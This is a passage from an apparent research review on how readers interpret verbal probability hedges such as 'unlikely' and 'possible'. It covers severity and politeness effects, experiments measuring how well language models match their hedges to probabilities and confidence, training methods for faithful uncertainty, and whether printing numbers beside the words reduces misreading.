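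Sympathetic phrases alone may not change how people read a hedge. In the second part of *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news*, other people rated the letters to patients and family doctors. The extra apologies in the patients' letters didn't change what readers thought the letters meant. If the same holds for chatbots, "I'm sorry you're going through this" won't make users take the "possibly" that follows to mean a higher probability.

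A user who suspects a chatbot of softening its message might sometimes be right. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in several invented social settings. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. When the models had to answer as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. The questions were the same, so the social setting alone changed how the models hedged.

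Models may also learn from people to understate bad news. Teigen describes doctors who say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and save "probably" for when they are quite certain. A model trained on text by such writers could use the words the same way simply by copying them. A user who took the model literally, assuming a machine has no reason to be kind, would then underestimate the risk. This is a guess, since nobody has shown that models do this with medical risks.

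### Whose blame would a chatbot avoid?

Readers may take a speaker's wish for self-protection into account more than the speaker's kindness. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* describes an experiment on human speakers' negated statements, such as "the food wasn't good", which people often take to mean that the food was bad. Readers interpreted these statements differently when they knew that the speaker liked to leave room to deny the harsher message later. They didn't reliably do so when they knew only that the speaker was polite.

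A chatbot's developer has a reputation to lose, even though the chatbot itself does not. Garvey and colleagues' finding about weaker selfish intentions may not help much here, because a user who sees no selfishness in the chatbot can still suspect the developer.

Such a suspicion could raise or lower the probability that users read into a hedge. Users who think the company plays down risks, to avoid alarming people or committing itself, should raise it, while those who think the company warns about everything for fear of a lawsuit should lower it. The second suspicion seems more natural for a medical warning, since a company has more to fear from a patient it failed to warn than from one it warned needlessly. If users reason this way, their suspicion that the company fears liability would work against the severity effect.

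### A reader's losses don't depend on the speaker

Asymmetric loss is the best reason to expect a severity effect with AI, because it does not depend on a speaker. Harris and colleagues found that people gave higher probability estimates for more severe outcomes even when a visual display, rather than a speaker, gave the probability.

Weather forecasters show a similar pattern. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* reports studies of Southeast Asian forecasters who use impact-based warnings, which place an expected event on a grid by its likelihood and the severity of its effects. When the forecasters converted other people's grid warnings into numerical probabilities, severity influenced their numbers. Politeness is an unlikely explanation, because a position on a grid can't spare anyone's feelings.

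The forecasters also seemed unaware that severity had influenced their own warnings, although the researchers say their materials weren't designed to test awareness properly. If severity influences people without their noticing, knowing that a machine wrote the sentence may not prevent it. The researchers consider the results consistent with asymmetric loss but say the mechanism needs further tests. The forecasters' job is also to warn the public, so they may fear missing a disaster more than ordinary readers do.

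Asymmetric loss can shift a reader's estimate further when a hedge is vaguer, so its effect with AI depends on how vague people find an assistant's words. As a rough estimate, we can use the 23-point range that English speakers gave to answer hedges in Terranova and colleagues' study, and treat every value in it as equally probable. A reader for whom guessing too low is one and a half times as bad as guessing too high should then guess about 2 points above the middle of the range. If guessing too low is four times as bad, the shift is about 7 points. This is roughly the size of the severity effect with human speakers, but we have assumed that people find an AI's "unlikely" about as vague as its "I think".

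People may find a hedge vaguer when an AI assistant writes it. Ulmer and colleagues note that a person tends to use the same phrase for the same level of confidence, so listeners can learn what a particular doctor means by "unlikely". Models are less consistent, so users have less chance to learn what a phrase means in a given model's answers. If the range of probabilities a phrase could mean widened from 23 to 40 percentage points, the shift in a reader's estimate would grow from 7 to 12 points when an error in one direction is four times as bad as an error in the other.

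Worried users may also get the least help working out what probability a hedge stands for. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Jackson and colleagues, who found that language models explained probabilities less often when the scenario was more severe or the user's wording was anxious. If a model writes "possibly" without explaining how likely that is, a frightened user may well assume a high probability.

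### Warnings that come with every answer

Users could also err in the opposite direction. Someone who has read "this could be serious, see a doctor" in answers about hiccups and paper cuts may stop paying attention to that warning, even when it matters.

Ignoring a routine warning can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose that 10% of the symptoms people ask about are serious. If the assistant gives the warning for a share s of the serious symptoms and a share h of the harmless ones, the chance that a symptom with a warning is serious is

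0.1 × s / (0.1 × s + 0.9 × h)

| Assistant | Warns about serious symptoms (s) | Warns about harmless symptoms (h) | Chance that a symptom with a warning is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Very cautious | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| Warns every time | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The very cautious assistant misses fewer serious cases than the selective one, but users learn almost nothing from its warning. A user who realizes this and reads "could be serious" as a 10% chance understands that assistant correctly. They will misread the phrase if they later move to a selective assistant, or the developer makes the old one more selective, and they still read it as 10% when it now means 31%.

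Whether users learn to ignore hedges depends on how often assistants hedge, which Ulmer and colleagues found varies greatly by model and subject. On factual questions, assistants have sometimes hedged too little. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 *Columbia Journalism Review* test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles. It was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its answers. Even if every hedge was on a wrong answer, about 89% of the wrong answers had none. Users can't have learned to ignore hedges from answers like those. They are more likely to learn it from a disclaimer that never changes, or from answers on subjects such as health, if assistants routinely add cautions there.

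People may also discount a message because of who wrote it, whatever its wording. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* describes an experiment in which people rated a company's press release 4.82 out of 7 for credibility when they thought a person had written it and 4.38 when they thought an AI had. But people are suspicious of press releases in a crisis anyway, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people believed chatbots' answers too readily. A general distrust of AI is therefore a poor predictor of how users will take a medical warning.

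High stakes may protect users from some of this. Ulmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that even users who know that models make things up scrutinize the answers only when an error would have serious consequences. A user who skims past "may vary" in a recipe might stop at the same words in an answer about insulin. Closer attention may help users notice a hedge, but they could still misread it.

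Severity could then partly correct the error. Suppose a user has learned to read "could be serious" as 10%, the selective assistant's warning means 31%, and the thought of a heart attack adds 5 points. The user ends up at 15%, which is less than half the true figure but closer to it than the 10% they would have given for something milder. If a user instead read "unlikely" as a higher probability than it really meant, the same 5 points would increase the error.

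## Do models choose words that match the probability they mean?

When given a probability to describe, the better recent models usually choose about the right word. But models tend to associate many of these words with higher probabilities than people do, so a reader may infer a lower probability than the model meant. Hedges are less reliable when they express a model's confidence in its own answer. If a model writes "probably" about a fact, a user often can't infer much about how sure the model is, though training can make its hedges more informative.

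All the experiments in this section tested AI models. The human figures beside them come from surveys about words used by people or words not attributed to any speaker.

### From a model's probability to a reader's

Suppose a user whose face has already swollen once on a blood-pressure tablet asks whether it would happen again. The assistant puts the chance at 73% and writes that it is "likely". If someone asked the assistant what "likely" means, it would answer 80%. The user reads the word as 65%. The user's error then splits into two parts:

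reading − model's probability = (reading − model's number for the word) + (model's number for the word − model's probability)

65 − 73 = (65 − 80) + (80 − 73)

−8 = −15 + 7

The 73% is invented, but the two parts of the error are realistic in size. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024, since published in *npj Complexity*), Tang, Shen and Kejriwal compared models' interpretations of 17 phrases with those of 123 people. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from the human median. Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article from the researchers' institute, reports that people took "likely" to mean about two-thirds, while GPT-4 was often closer to four-fifths.

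In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave GPT-4o a probability and asked for a word to express it, then asked separately what number the word meant. The two numbers differed by 7 points on average.

In this example the two errors partly cancel. If the assistant had started from 87%, they would have added up to 22 points.

A severity effect would bring this user's reading closer to what the assistant meant. If the swelling is dangerous and the user adds 3 to 8 points for that reason, as readers seem to do with human speakers, the reading rises to between 68% and 73%.

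### What models take the words to mean

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of eleven words describes, from "impossible" to "certain". Each model answered ten times per word. The prompt stated that higher numbers mean more likely, because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. The team compared the answers with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990.

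On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and they matched people closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put near 51% and people near 37%. Other surveys have found human averages of 42% and 43% for this word, so the size of the gap depends partly on which survey is used.

The models read most of the other words as a higher chance too. Petridis and colleagues report how far the numbers for pairs of opposites fall short of 100%, and from this we can work out how much higher the models' numbers were for the average word in each pair:

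| Pair | People's numbers added together | Models' numbers added together | Average difference per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely, very likely | 93% | 95.7% | 1.4 points |
| Improbable, probable | 84% | 91.3% | 3.6 points |
| Unlikely, likely | 85% | 95.7% | 5.4 points |

Someone who interprets such a model's "unlikely" as they would a person's will underestimate the intended probability by about 5 percentage points. This error is about as large as the severity effect but in the opposite direction.

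In tests by Petridis and colleagues, models assigned higher probabilities than people did to both negative and positive words. The upward bias was larger for negative words, but only by an average of 2.1 points (median 0.9), and the difference was borderline by the usual standard (p = .05 on one test and .067 on another). It was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers. The team describes the upward bias for negative words as systematic in the abstract, but in the body of the paper calls the extra bias no more than suggestive. A bias specific to negative words would matter because doctors and assistants often use "unlikely" to reassure people.

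Having to explain their answers made most models more consistent from one answer to the next, but it also made them differ more from each other. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, became erratic. It sometimes gave explanations that put "impossible" at 50%, and at least once it reversed the scale and answered 90%.

The older models in Tang and colleagues' study also differed from people mainly in the middle of the scale. In the 2024 version of the study, GPT-4's answers differed reliably from people's for 12 of the 17 phrases, and Ballon reports 13 for the published version. GPT-4's answers did not differ reliably for "almost certain", "highly likely" or "about even". GPT-3.5 was usually closer to people than GPT-4 was, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily match people better.

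A model's own opinion can also distort how it interprets someone else's words. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave ten models sentences of the form "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. The models had no way to check whether the statement was true, so they could rely only on the wording. Seven of the ten matched the typical human answers more closely than the average individual did.

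The team then used well-known facts and falsehoods. The six best models gave numbers that were 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, even though they were still asked what the speaker believed. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller gap.

This resembles the base-rate effect in human readers, and the same weighted average can describe it. If a model assigns true statements a probability of 100% and false ones 0% from outside knowledge, the two differ by 100 points. The weight on the word itself is then 1 − 7/100, or 0.93, for a typical word, but only about 0.5 for "possible".

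The distortion can carry over into what a model writes. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines on two passages in which scientists thought a claim was "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and a higher risk of autism. The model's opinion made these headlines more accurate. But a patient who asks an assistant to summarize a specialist's letter wants the specialist's estimate, and the model's may be wrong. The models tested were from 2024, so the size of the distortion may have changed.

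### Which word a model picks for a number

Petridis and colleagues had all 19 models convert random whole numbers from 0 to 100 into words and back into numbers. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. If a model uses only a few phrases, and they stand for k different values, its average error is at least 25/k points.

| Model | Different values used | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
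|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 points | 4.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 points | 6.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 points | 15.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 points | 26.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 points | 27.0 points |

The large models lose little accuracy when they put a probability into words, while some small ones do worse than if they had always answered 50%. Small models matter here because developers offer them for quick, cheap answers. No published test of this kind appears to cover models released in late 2026. Since size helped within most model families, the newest large models may well match or beat GPT-5.5.

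A low error doesn't guarantee that people will understand the model. A model could always use "likely" for 80% and convert the word back to 80%, but its readers would still take it to mean 65%. Whole-number percentages also leave out most drug risks. An average error of 4.5 percentage points is small compared with a 60% chance, but it is 45 times a risk of 0.1%.

A model may have to describe a forecast that another program made. In Tang and colleagues' study, GPT-4 saw 20 measurements, such as the heights of specimens, and chose a phrase for the probability that the next one would fall within a certain range. It did better than random guessing, but it often kept the same phrase when the probability rose.

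*Consistent but Miscalibrated*, from July 2026, tests nine models on a harder version of this task. Each model received 100 simulated estimates of a risk, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. It had to describe the risk with one of the climate panel's seven likelihood terms, and the forecast's uncertainty with one of seven terms from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". Each set of estimates was centred on a value from 5% to 95%. The scenarios were about floods, cancer, a severe allergic reaction to a drug, gambling, restaurants or the northern lights.

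The main score measures whether the terms are in the right order. It rises when forecasts with stronger terms have higher values, and it falls when a model leaves some of the seven terms unused. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the next best model, Qwen3 32B, scored 0.78. The researchers also compared the models' choices with the midpoints of reference ranges for the terms, drawn from the climate panel and other expert work. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, and most of the others by 24 to 41.

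Even a model that follows an official scale perfectly can mislead an ordinary reader. The midpoint of the climate panel's range for "likely" is 83%, while people's average readings of the word range from about 65% to 72%. The reader's estimate would therefore be 11 to 18 points too low.

For uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40. The models described almost every forecast as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". Giving them the exact figures instead of the 100 estimates didn't help, so they seem to struggle with choosing words rather than with arithmetic.

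The test may explain part of the low score, though. For a risk centred on 25%, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 6 points in the vaguest forecast and 1.4 points in the most precise one, and a person might reasonably call both "somewhat certain". The score also penalises unused terms heavily. In one version, a model that ordered every forecast correctly but used only two of the seven terms would get √(2/7), or 0.53. GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57 when the researchers instead scored the answers against the variance of the forecast.

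The stakes had no consistent effect on either score. This is weaker evidence against a severity effect than it seems, because the scores depend on the order of a model's terms within each story. Suppose a model called an allergic reaction "likely" from 45% upwards but called a good restaurant "likely" only from 65%. It would be exaggerating the more serious risk, but its score might hardly change, because its terms would still be in the right order within each story. The researchers also point out that the six stories weren't a balanced set. GPT-5.4's behaviour is better evidence, because it chose a single term for each value and the story made little difference to which term it chose.

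### Medical words and anxious questions

In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) tested how models explain words like "rare" to patients. In March 2025, they sent 800 prompts each to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded by newer models. The prompts imitated patients' questions and varied in how severe the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious. The models could answer freely in one experiment but had to give a single number in the other.

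These are some of the numbers for mild conditions and calm questions, next to the official European definitions and the human averages from Andreadis and colleagues' review:

| Word | Official range | People's average | Models' average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6%, 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5%, 15.0% |
| Unlikely | none | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.0%, 20.5% |
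| Possible | none | 43.3% | 30.0% | 13.8%, 55.5% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5%, 65.5% |
| Likely | none | 71.9% | 69.1% | 66.8%, 74.2% |

A patient who asks one of these assistants what "rare" means on a leaflet would probably get a more accurate figure than their own guess, but still about 42 times the official maximum. That figure would be a factual error, because the European definition for leaflets is public.

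The probability given for "common" depended heavily on the model. It was 16.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 65.5% for Gemini 2.0, so a patient who asked both would get figures that differ by about a factor of four.

These models don't show the general upward bias that Petridis and colleagues found. For "rare", "uncommon", "possible" and "common", the models' average estimate was lower than people's. The medical setting may explain the difference, since most side effects are infrequent and a model could lower its estimate to reflect that, as people do. But the two studies also used different models and different human surveys.

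When the models could answer freely, most of them rarely gave a number. ChatGPT-4o gave none in 93.5% of its answers, Gemini 2.0 in 93.0%, Grok 2.0 in 76.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30.9%. A severe condition multiplied the odds of getting no number by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no number in 38.5% of its answers about severe conditions. If half of the prompts were about severe conditions, the share for mild ones must have been about 23%.

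When the models had to give a number, severity or anxiety also changed the number they gave for 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word. It's unclear whether this is a severity effect, because Jackson and colleagues don't report whether the numbers rose or fell, or how much of the change came from severity rather than anxiety. Some of the models also repeated the same number so consistently that even a very small change would be statistically significant.

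The July 2026 study found no consistent effect of stakes, but its design made an effect of severity less likely to appear. Its models had to pick a term from a list, so they couldn't decline to answer when the outcome was grave, and Jackson and colleagues found the clearest effect in such refusals. The models were also given the probabilities, whereas a patient who asks what "rare" means supplies no number, and none of the prompts came from a frightened patient. A model could therefore use the same words for a 15% risk of a rash and a 15% risk of liver failure, and still be less likely to give a figure for liver failure when asked. The two studies also used different models, so some of the difference in their results may reflect changes in the models.

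### Do answer hedges follow the model's confidence?

When a model answers a factual question, there is no forecast to compare its hedge with, so researchers have to estimate the model's confidence, usually by asking the same question many times. If 17 of 20 answers name the same film director, the model's confidence in that name is 85%. A hedge is faithful if it matches this figure, and calibrated if it matches how often such answers are right. A model that names the same wrong director every time and says it is certain is faithful but badly calibrated.

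With ordinary prompts, a model's hedges barely indicate whether its answer is right. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* reports roughly how often a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. On a set of hard factual questions, GPT-5 scored 50% with an ordinary prompt and 53% when told to hedge if unsure. The same instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 62% to 82%, so some models can hedge much better than they do by default. GPT-5's hedges also improved when it reasoned more before answering.

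Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used the correctness of GPT-4o's answers to estimate the probability that each of its hedges corresponds to. On a set of science questions, the estimate for "almost certain" was 68%, compared with 92% in human ratings. "Very likely" was 36%, far below "I think" at 71%. "Likely" was 0%, perhaps because the model rarely used it, so some of these values can't be taken literally. But they suggest that human ratings of hedges are a poor guide to how often GPT-4o is right.

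This might not matter if each model used its hedges consistently, because a regular user could then learn that one assistant's "perhaps" means 80%. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in other sentences with the same hedge.

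For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 11 points on new questions of the same kind and by 26 points on other kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but this may be partly because its hedges all stood for similar levels of confidence. The standard deviation of those levels was only 8% of their average.

The order of the hedges was more stable than their values, mostly because the models distinguish hedged from unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between the orders in different sets of questions was 0.86, but fell to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. A user can therefore learn much more from whether an assistant hedges than from which hedge it uses.

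### Teaching a model to hedge

Developers can train a model to match its hedges to its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* introduces a method called faithful uncertainty tuning, in which a model learns from its own answers after the researchers have added suitable hedges:

1. Ask the model a question and take one of its answers.
2. Split the answer into separate claims.
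3. Compare each claim with the model's other answers to the same question. The share of answers that don't contradict the claim is the model's confidence in it.
4. Look up the hedge for that level of confidence in a table based on average human readings. For example, 20–30% is "unlikely", 40–55% is "possible", 55–70% is "likely" and anything over 90% is "certain".
5. Rewrite the claim so that it includes the hedge.

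The researchers did this for ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions, skipping the second step because at least 98% of the answers contained only one claim. They then trained the model further on the rewritten answers. The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

To measure the result, they gave each answer a score:

score = 1 − |how certain the answer sounds − model's confidence|

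An answer that sounds 90% certain when the model's confidence is 60% scores 0.7. The researchers averaged the scores within ten bands of confidence and then averaged the bands. A model that always sounds certain therefore gets about 0.5, because it scores about 0.05 in the lowest band and 0.95 in the highest. This was roughly where the untrained models started. The results for OLMo2 13B, a small open model, were:

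| | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with an ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Score when asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Score after tuning | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Right answers before tuning | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Right answers after tuning | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |

On PopQA, which supplied the training questions, tuning closed slightly more than half of the gap between 0.52 and a perfect score. Scores also improved on the other two sets, though accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points across the three. The improvement didn't depend on the particular hedges, since a different list of words gave a score of 0.80.

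The measure may work less well for models that reason at length before they answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that these models' confidence often falls within a narrow range, which leaves many of the fixed bands with few or no answers. The paper instead uses bands with equal numbers of answers.

A hedge can also mislead the reader when it matches the model's confidence. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the tuned OLMo2 model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. On PopQA, 34% of its answers contained "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". These words describe how likely something is to be true, but the model used them to express how unsure it was of its answer. A model that gives a different name nearly every time it is asked doesn't know the answer. "I don't know" would be clearer, because a user who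 reads "impossible" will conclude that the person named was definitely not the director.

Other training methods have helped too. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* trained Qwen3 8B on hedged sentences that larger models had written for 200 questions. The chance that a right answer sounded more confident than a wrong one rose from 50% to 73% on Natural Questions and from 48% to 58% on a harder set.

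*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards rather than by copying examples. Its table of hedges also comes from human ratings, sorted into bands of 5 percentage points. On questions where Llama 3.1 8B was at most 50% confident, the model's average scores after training ranged from 0.62 to 0.90, depending on its level of confidence and how the researchers had ranked the training data.

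Developers can also change the prompt instead of the model. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of the field, lists the prompting method MetaFaith among those that make hedges more faithful. But when Liu and Cohan told four models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty, the models' hedges became harder to tell apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of confidence between hedges fell from 29% of the average to 13%.

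Nearly all of this training used trivia and other short factual questions, so we can only infer that the same methods would work for the chance of a drug reaction. The tables would also need to change, because they give one average reading per word, whatever the outcome. If people read "unlikely" as 20% for a rash and 25% for an equally common but dangerous reaction, a model must describe the dangerous one with a phrase that suggests a lower probability to convey the same chance. Even tables with separate readings for each outcome would fail for a risk of 0.1%, because people read the weakest ordinary phrases as several percent.

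## Do numbers, or numbers beside words, prevent the misreading?

Stating the probability as a number prevents much of the misreading. Many more readers then understand roughly what the writer meant, and a number alone works about as well as a number beside a word. But three or four readers in ten still give an estimate outside the intended range. Readers may also think a serious outcome is more likely than a mild one with the same number, and the word "unlikely" still affects their estimates somewhat even with "20%" next to it.

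Participants in all these experiments read forecasts from human experts, official bodies, or imaginary doctors and friends, so applying the results to an AI assistant is an inference.

### How many readers get the intended probability

The climate panel publishes a table that defines its likelihood terms, but readers have to look it up. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether putting the numbers in the sentence would help. They gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences taken or adapted from the panel's 2007 report. One group saw only the words, and another could open the panel's table with a click. A third group saw the official range of numbers beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range. Everyone then estimated the probability the panel had in mind.

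When the sentence contained no numbers, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the official range, even though about half of these participants could consult the table. The share was 41% when the sentence included numbers. Without numbers, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so the word "very" made no difference to the typical answer. With numbers, the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%.

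Even 17% is well above the official limit of 10% for "very unlikely", which may be partly due to how the sentences were worded. Three of the six that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" had a second negative, such as a statement that cyclones are unlikely not to become more intense. A reader who missed the second negative would have given a high probability instead of a low one, whether or not the sentence included a number.

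Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test with 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports and the agencies' official scale. They measured agreement by how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If a participant says that "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points of a combined 19, so the score is 53%. The average score was 66% when the official numbers appeared in brackets after the word, and 32% in the control group, which saw only the words.

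Neither experiment tested a number without a word, but Mandel and Irwin (2021) did in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. They showed 1,202 people in Canada and the United States a forecast about civilians in a humanitarian crisis. The forecast used NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%.

| Experiment | Measure of agreement | Word only | Word and number | Number only |
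|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues | Best estimates inside the official range | 47% | 59% | not tested |
| Wintle and colleagues | Average overlap with the official range | 32% | 66% | not tested |
| Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates inside the official range | 40% | 69% | 69% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that the number produces the agreement and the word adds nothing to it. It also shows that numbers are imperfect, because 31% of the people who read the range gave a best estimate outside it.

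Mandel and Irwin's results for words alone may be unusually poor. The median answer in their words-only group was at or close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". About 37% of that group answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of the mixed-format group and 6% of the numbers-only group. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people can't turn a probability word into a number, since 11% of the words-only group answered 50% and gave almost no range around it. In most other research, people read "unlikely" as about 20%, so a more attentive audience might do better with words. But numbers still had the advantage after Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who had answered about 50%.

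### A table that readers have to look up

Official scales usually sit in a separate table, which works badly. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, neither a link to the table nor a box that appeared under the mouse pointer helped substantially. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people had noticed the box. Wintle and colleagues also report that participants in a study by Budescu's team opened the table only about one time in eight.

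Everyone in Mandel and Irwin's experiment saw the NATO scale at the start, and about half chose to look at it again before answering. Among people who had only the word, those who looked again gave answers that matched the scale better, but still less well than the answers of people who had the number in the sentence. Including numbers in the scale itself, rather than only listing the words in order, also made little difference. A developer's page defining what its assistant means by "unlikely" would therefore probably do little for most users.

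### When the word and the number disagree

Adding a word to a number can make the misreading worse. Mandel and Irwin describe a 2016 experiment by Knapp and colleagues in which two groups estimated the risks of a cancer treatment. One group read words with numbers, such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10", and the other read only the numbers. Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that saw words overestimated them far more.

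This seems to contradict the NATO result, in which the word was harmless. A likely explanation is that "unlikely" fits a range of 10–40%, while "common" suggests far more than 1 in 10. We can describe this with the same kind of weighted average that fits the base-rate effect:

reading = w × word + (1 − w) × number

Suppose that readers give the word a weight of only 0.1. The weight is invented, but the readings of the words alone are the averages from Andreadis and colleagues' review of health studies:

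| Phrase | Reading of the word alone | Reading of the whole phrase | Reading ÷ printed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely (20%) | 17.7% | 19.8% | 1.0 |
| Common (5%) | 58.7% | 10.4% | 2.1 |
| Rare (0.1%) | 10.0% | 1.1% | 11 |

In "unlikely (20%)", the word and the number agree, so the word doesn't distort the reader's estimate. In "rare (0.1%)", a reader who almost ignores the word still estimates the risk at eleven times the printed figure. If people read mixed phrases in roughly this way, the mixed format is safest for moderate probabilities and least safe for the tiny ones that drug warnings often involve.

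### Does a number remove the severity effect?

A number should weaken any severity effect that comes from vagueness. If "unlikely" could mean anything from 5% to 35%, a reader who is afraid of guessing too low can pick a figure near the top of that range, whereas "20%" gives them no range to pick from.

A number doesn't stop the reader from wondering whether the speaker is being kind. Sirota and Juanchich (2012), in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, ran four experiments on predictions such as a 50% probability that someone's shares will lose their value. Two experiments varied whether the speaker was blunt or tactful, and the other two varied how much politeness the people in the conversation needed. Some participants took the number as a plain statement of chance, while others took it as a way of softening bad news, and the two interpretations led to different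 perceptions of the risk. The same happened with 30% and 70%, and with ratios such as "1 chance in 3".

In their 2015 paper, Sirota and Juanchich also report that when people assumed a speaker was being polite or cautious, they took a bad outcome to be more likely than the stated number, just as they did with words. That seems plausible when a friend says "fifty-fifty". People have less reason to suspect tact when an assistant attributes a figure to a clinical trial, though none of these experiments tested such a figure.

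A reader can also accept a number and still feel that the event is more likely than that. Windschitl and Weber (1999), in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to rate, on scales without numbers, how certain the event seemed. Events with the same forecast percentage felt more or less certain depending on the context. An event could feel more certain because it seemed typical of its setting, regardless of how common people thought it was. For instance, a 5% chance of a snake bite might feel greater on a jungle trek than in a city park.

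An experimenter who asks for a percentage might miss a change in how certain people feel, because people can repeat the number they have just read. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* reviews several experiments in which scales without numbers detected such changes but numerical estimates did not. It suggests that being asked for a number reminds people of formal rules, which they then try to follow. In a paper for the US National Cancer Institute, Windschitl gives the example of a smoker who reports a 45% chance of dying from lung cancer. That figure may be an isolated belief, and a separate gut feeling may drive what the smoker does.

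A number could therefore hide a severity effect rather than remove it. Windschitl and Weber explain their results by how well an event fits its setting, not by how bad the event is, so the results show only that a severity effect is still possible when people are given a number.

Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola*, tested the effect of severity itself and found one even in numerical estimates. In the experiment, which Clelland's thesis describes in detail, 697 participants imagined a trip to Sierra Leone and a doctor telling them they had, for example, a 1 in 7 chance of catching either Ebola or Lyme disease. They then estimated their own chance from 0 to 100% and were told not to calculate it. On average, they overestimated the risk by 18.9 points for Ebola and 13.7 for Lyme disease. The true risks averaged about 14%, so their estimates averaged roughly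 33% for Ebola and 28% for Lyme disease.

The gap of 5 points is about as large as the severity effect for words, which suggests that a ratio offers no protection. But there are two reasons to be careful:

- Ebola and Lyme disease differ in more than severity. The text told participants that Ebola originated in sub-Saharan Africa, and many people associate it with the region, so it fits a trip to Sierra Leone much better than Lyme disease does. That is the kind of context that Windschitl and Weber found could change how certain a number feels.
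- Clelland excluded 142 people who admitted to calculating the answer, about a sixth of those who finished. They presumably got the risk right whichever disease they read about. The result therefore describes people who go by intuition, and the average over all readers would be smaller.

As in Clelland's experiment with "a few people", the question also concerned the participants' own risk, not what the doctor meant.

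Numbers may even make a severity effect easier to see, because they reduce the influence of rarity, which can otherwise cancel it. That would fit the survey by Webster and colleagues, in which the lower answers for severe side effects disappeared when each word had the official frequency beside it.

### Filling in the blank after "unlikely (20%)"

Suppose a geologist has records of past floods on a river. All spread at least 2 km from the bank, half reached 6 km, one in five reached 8 km, and none reached 12 km. Someone has to complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, the answer is 8 km.

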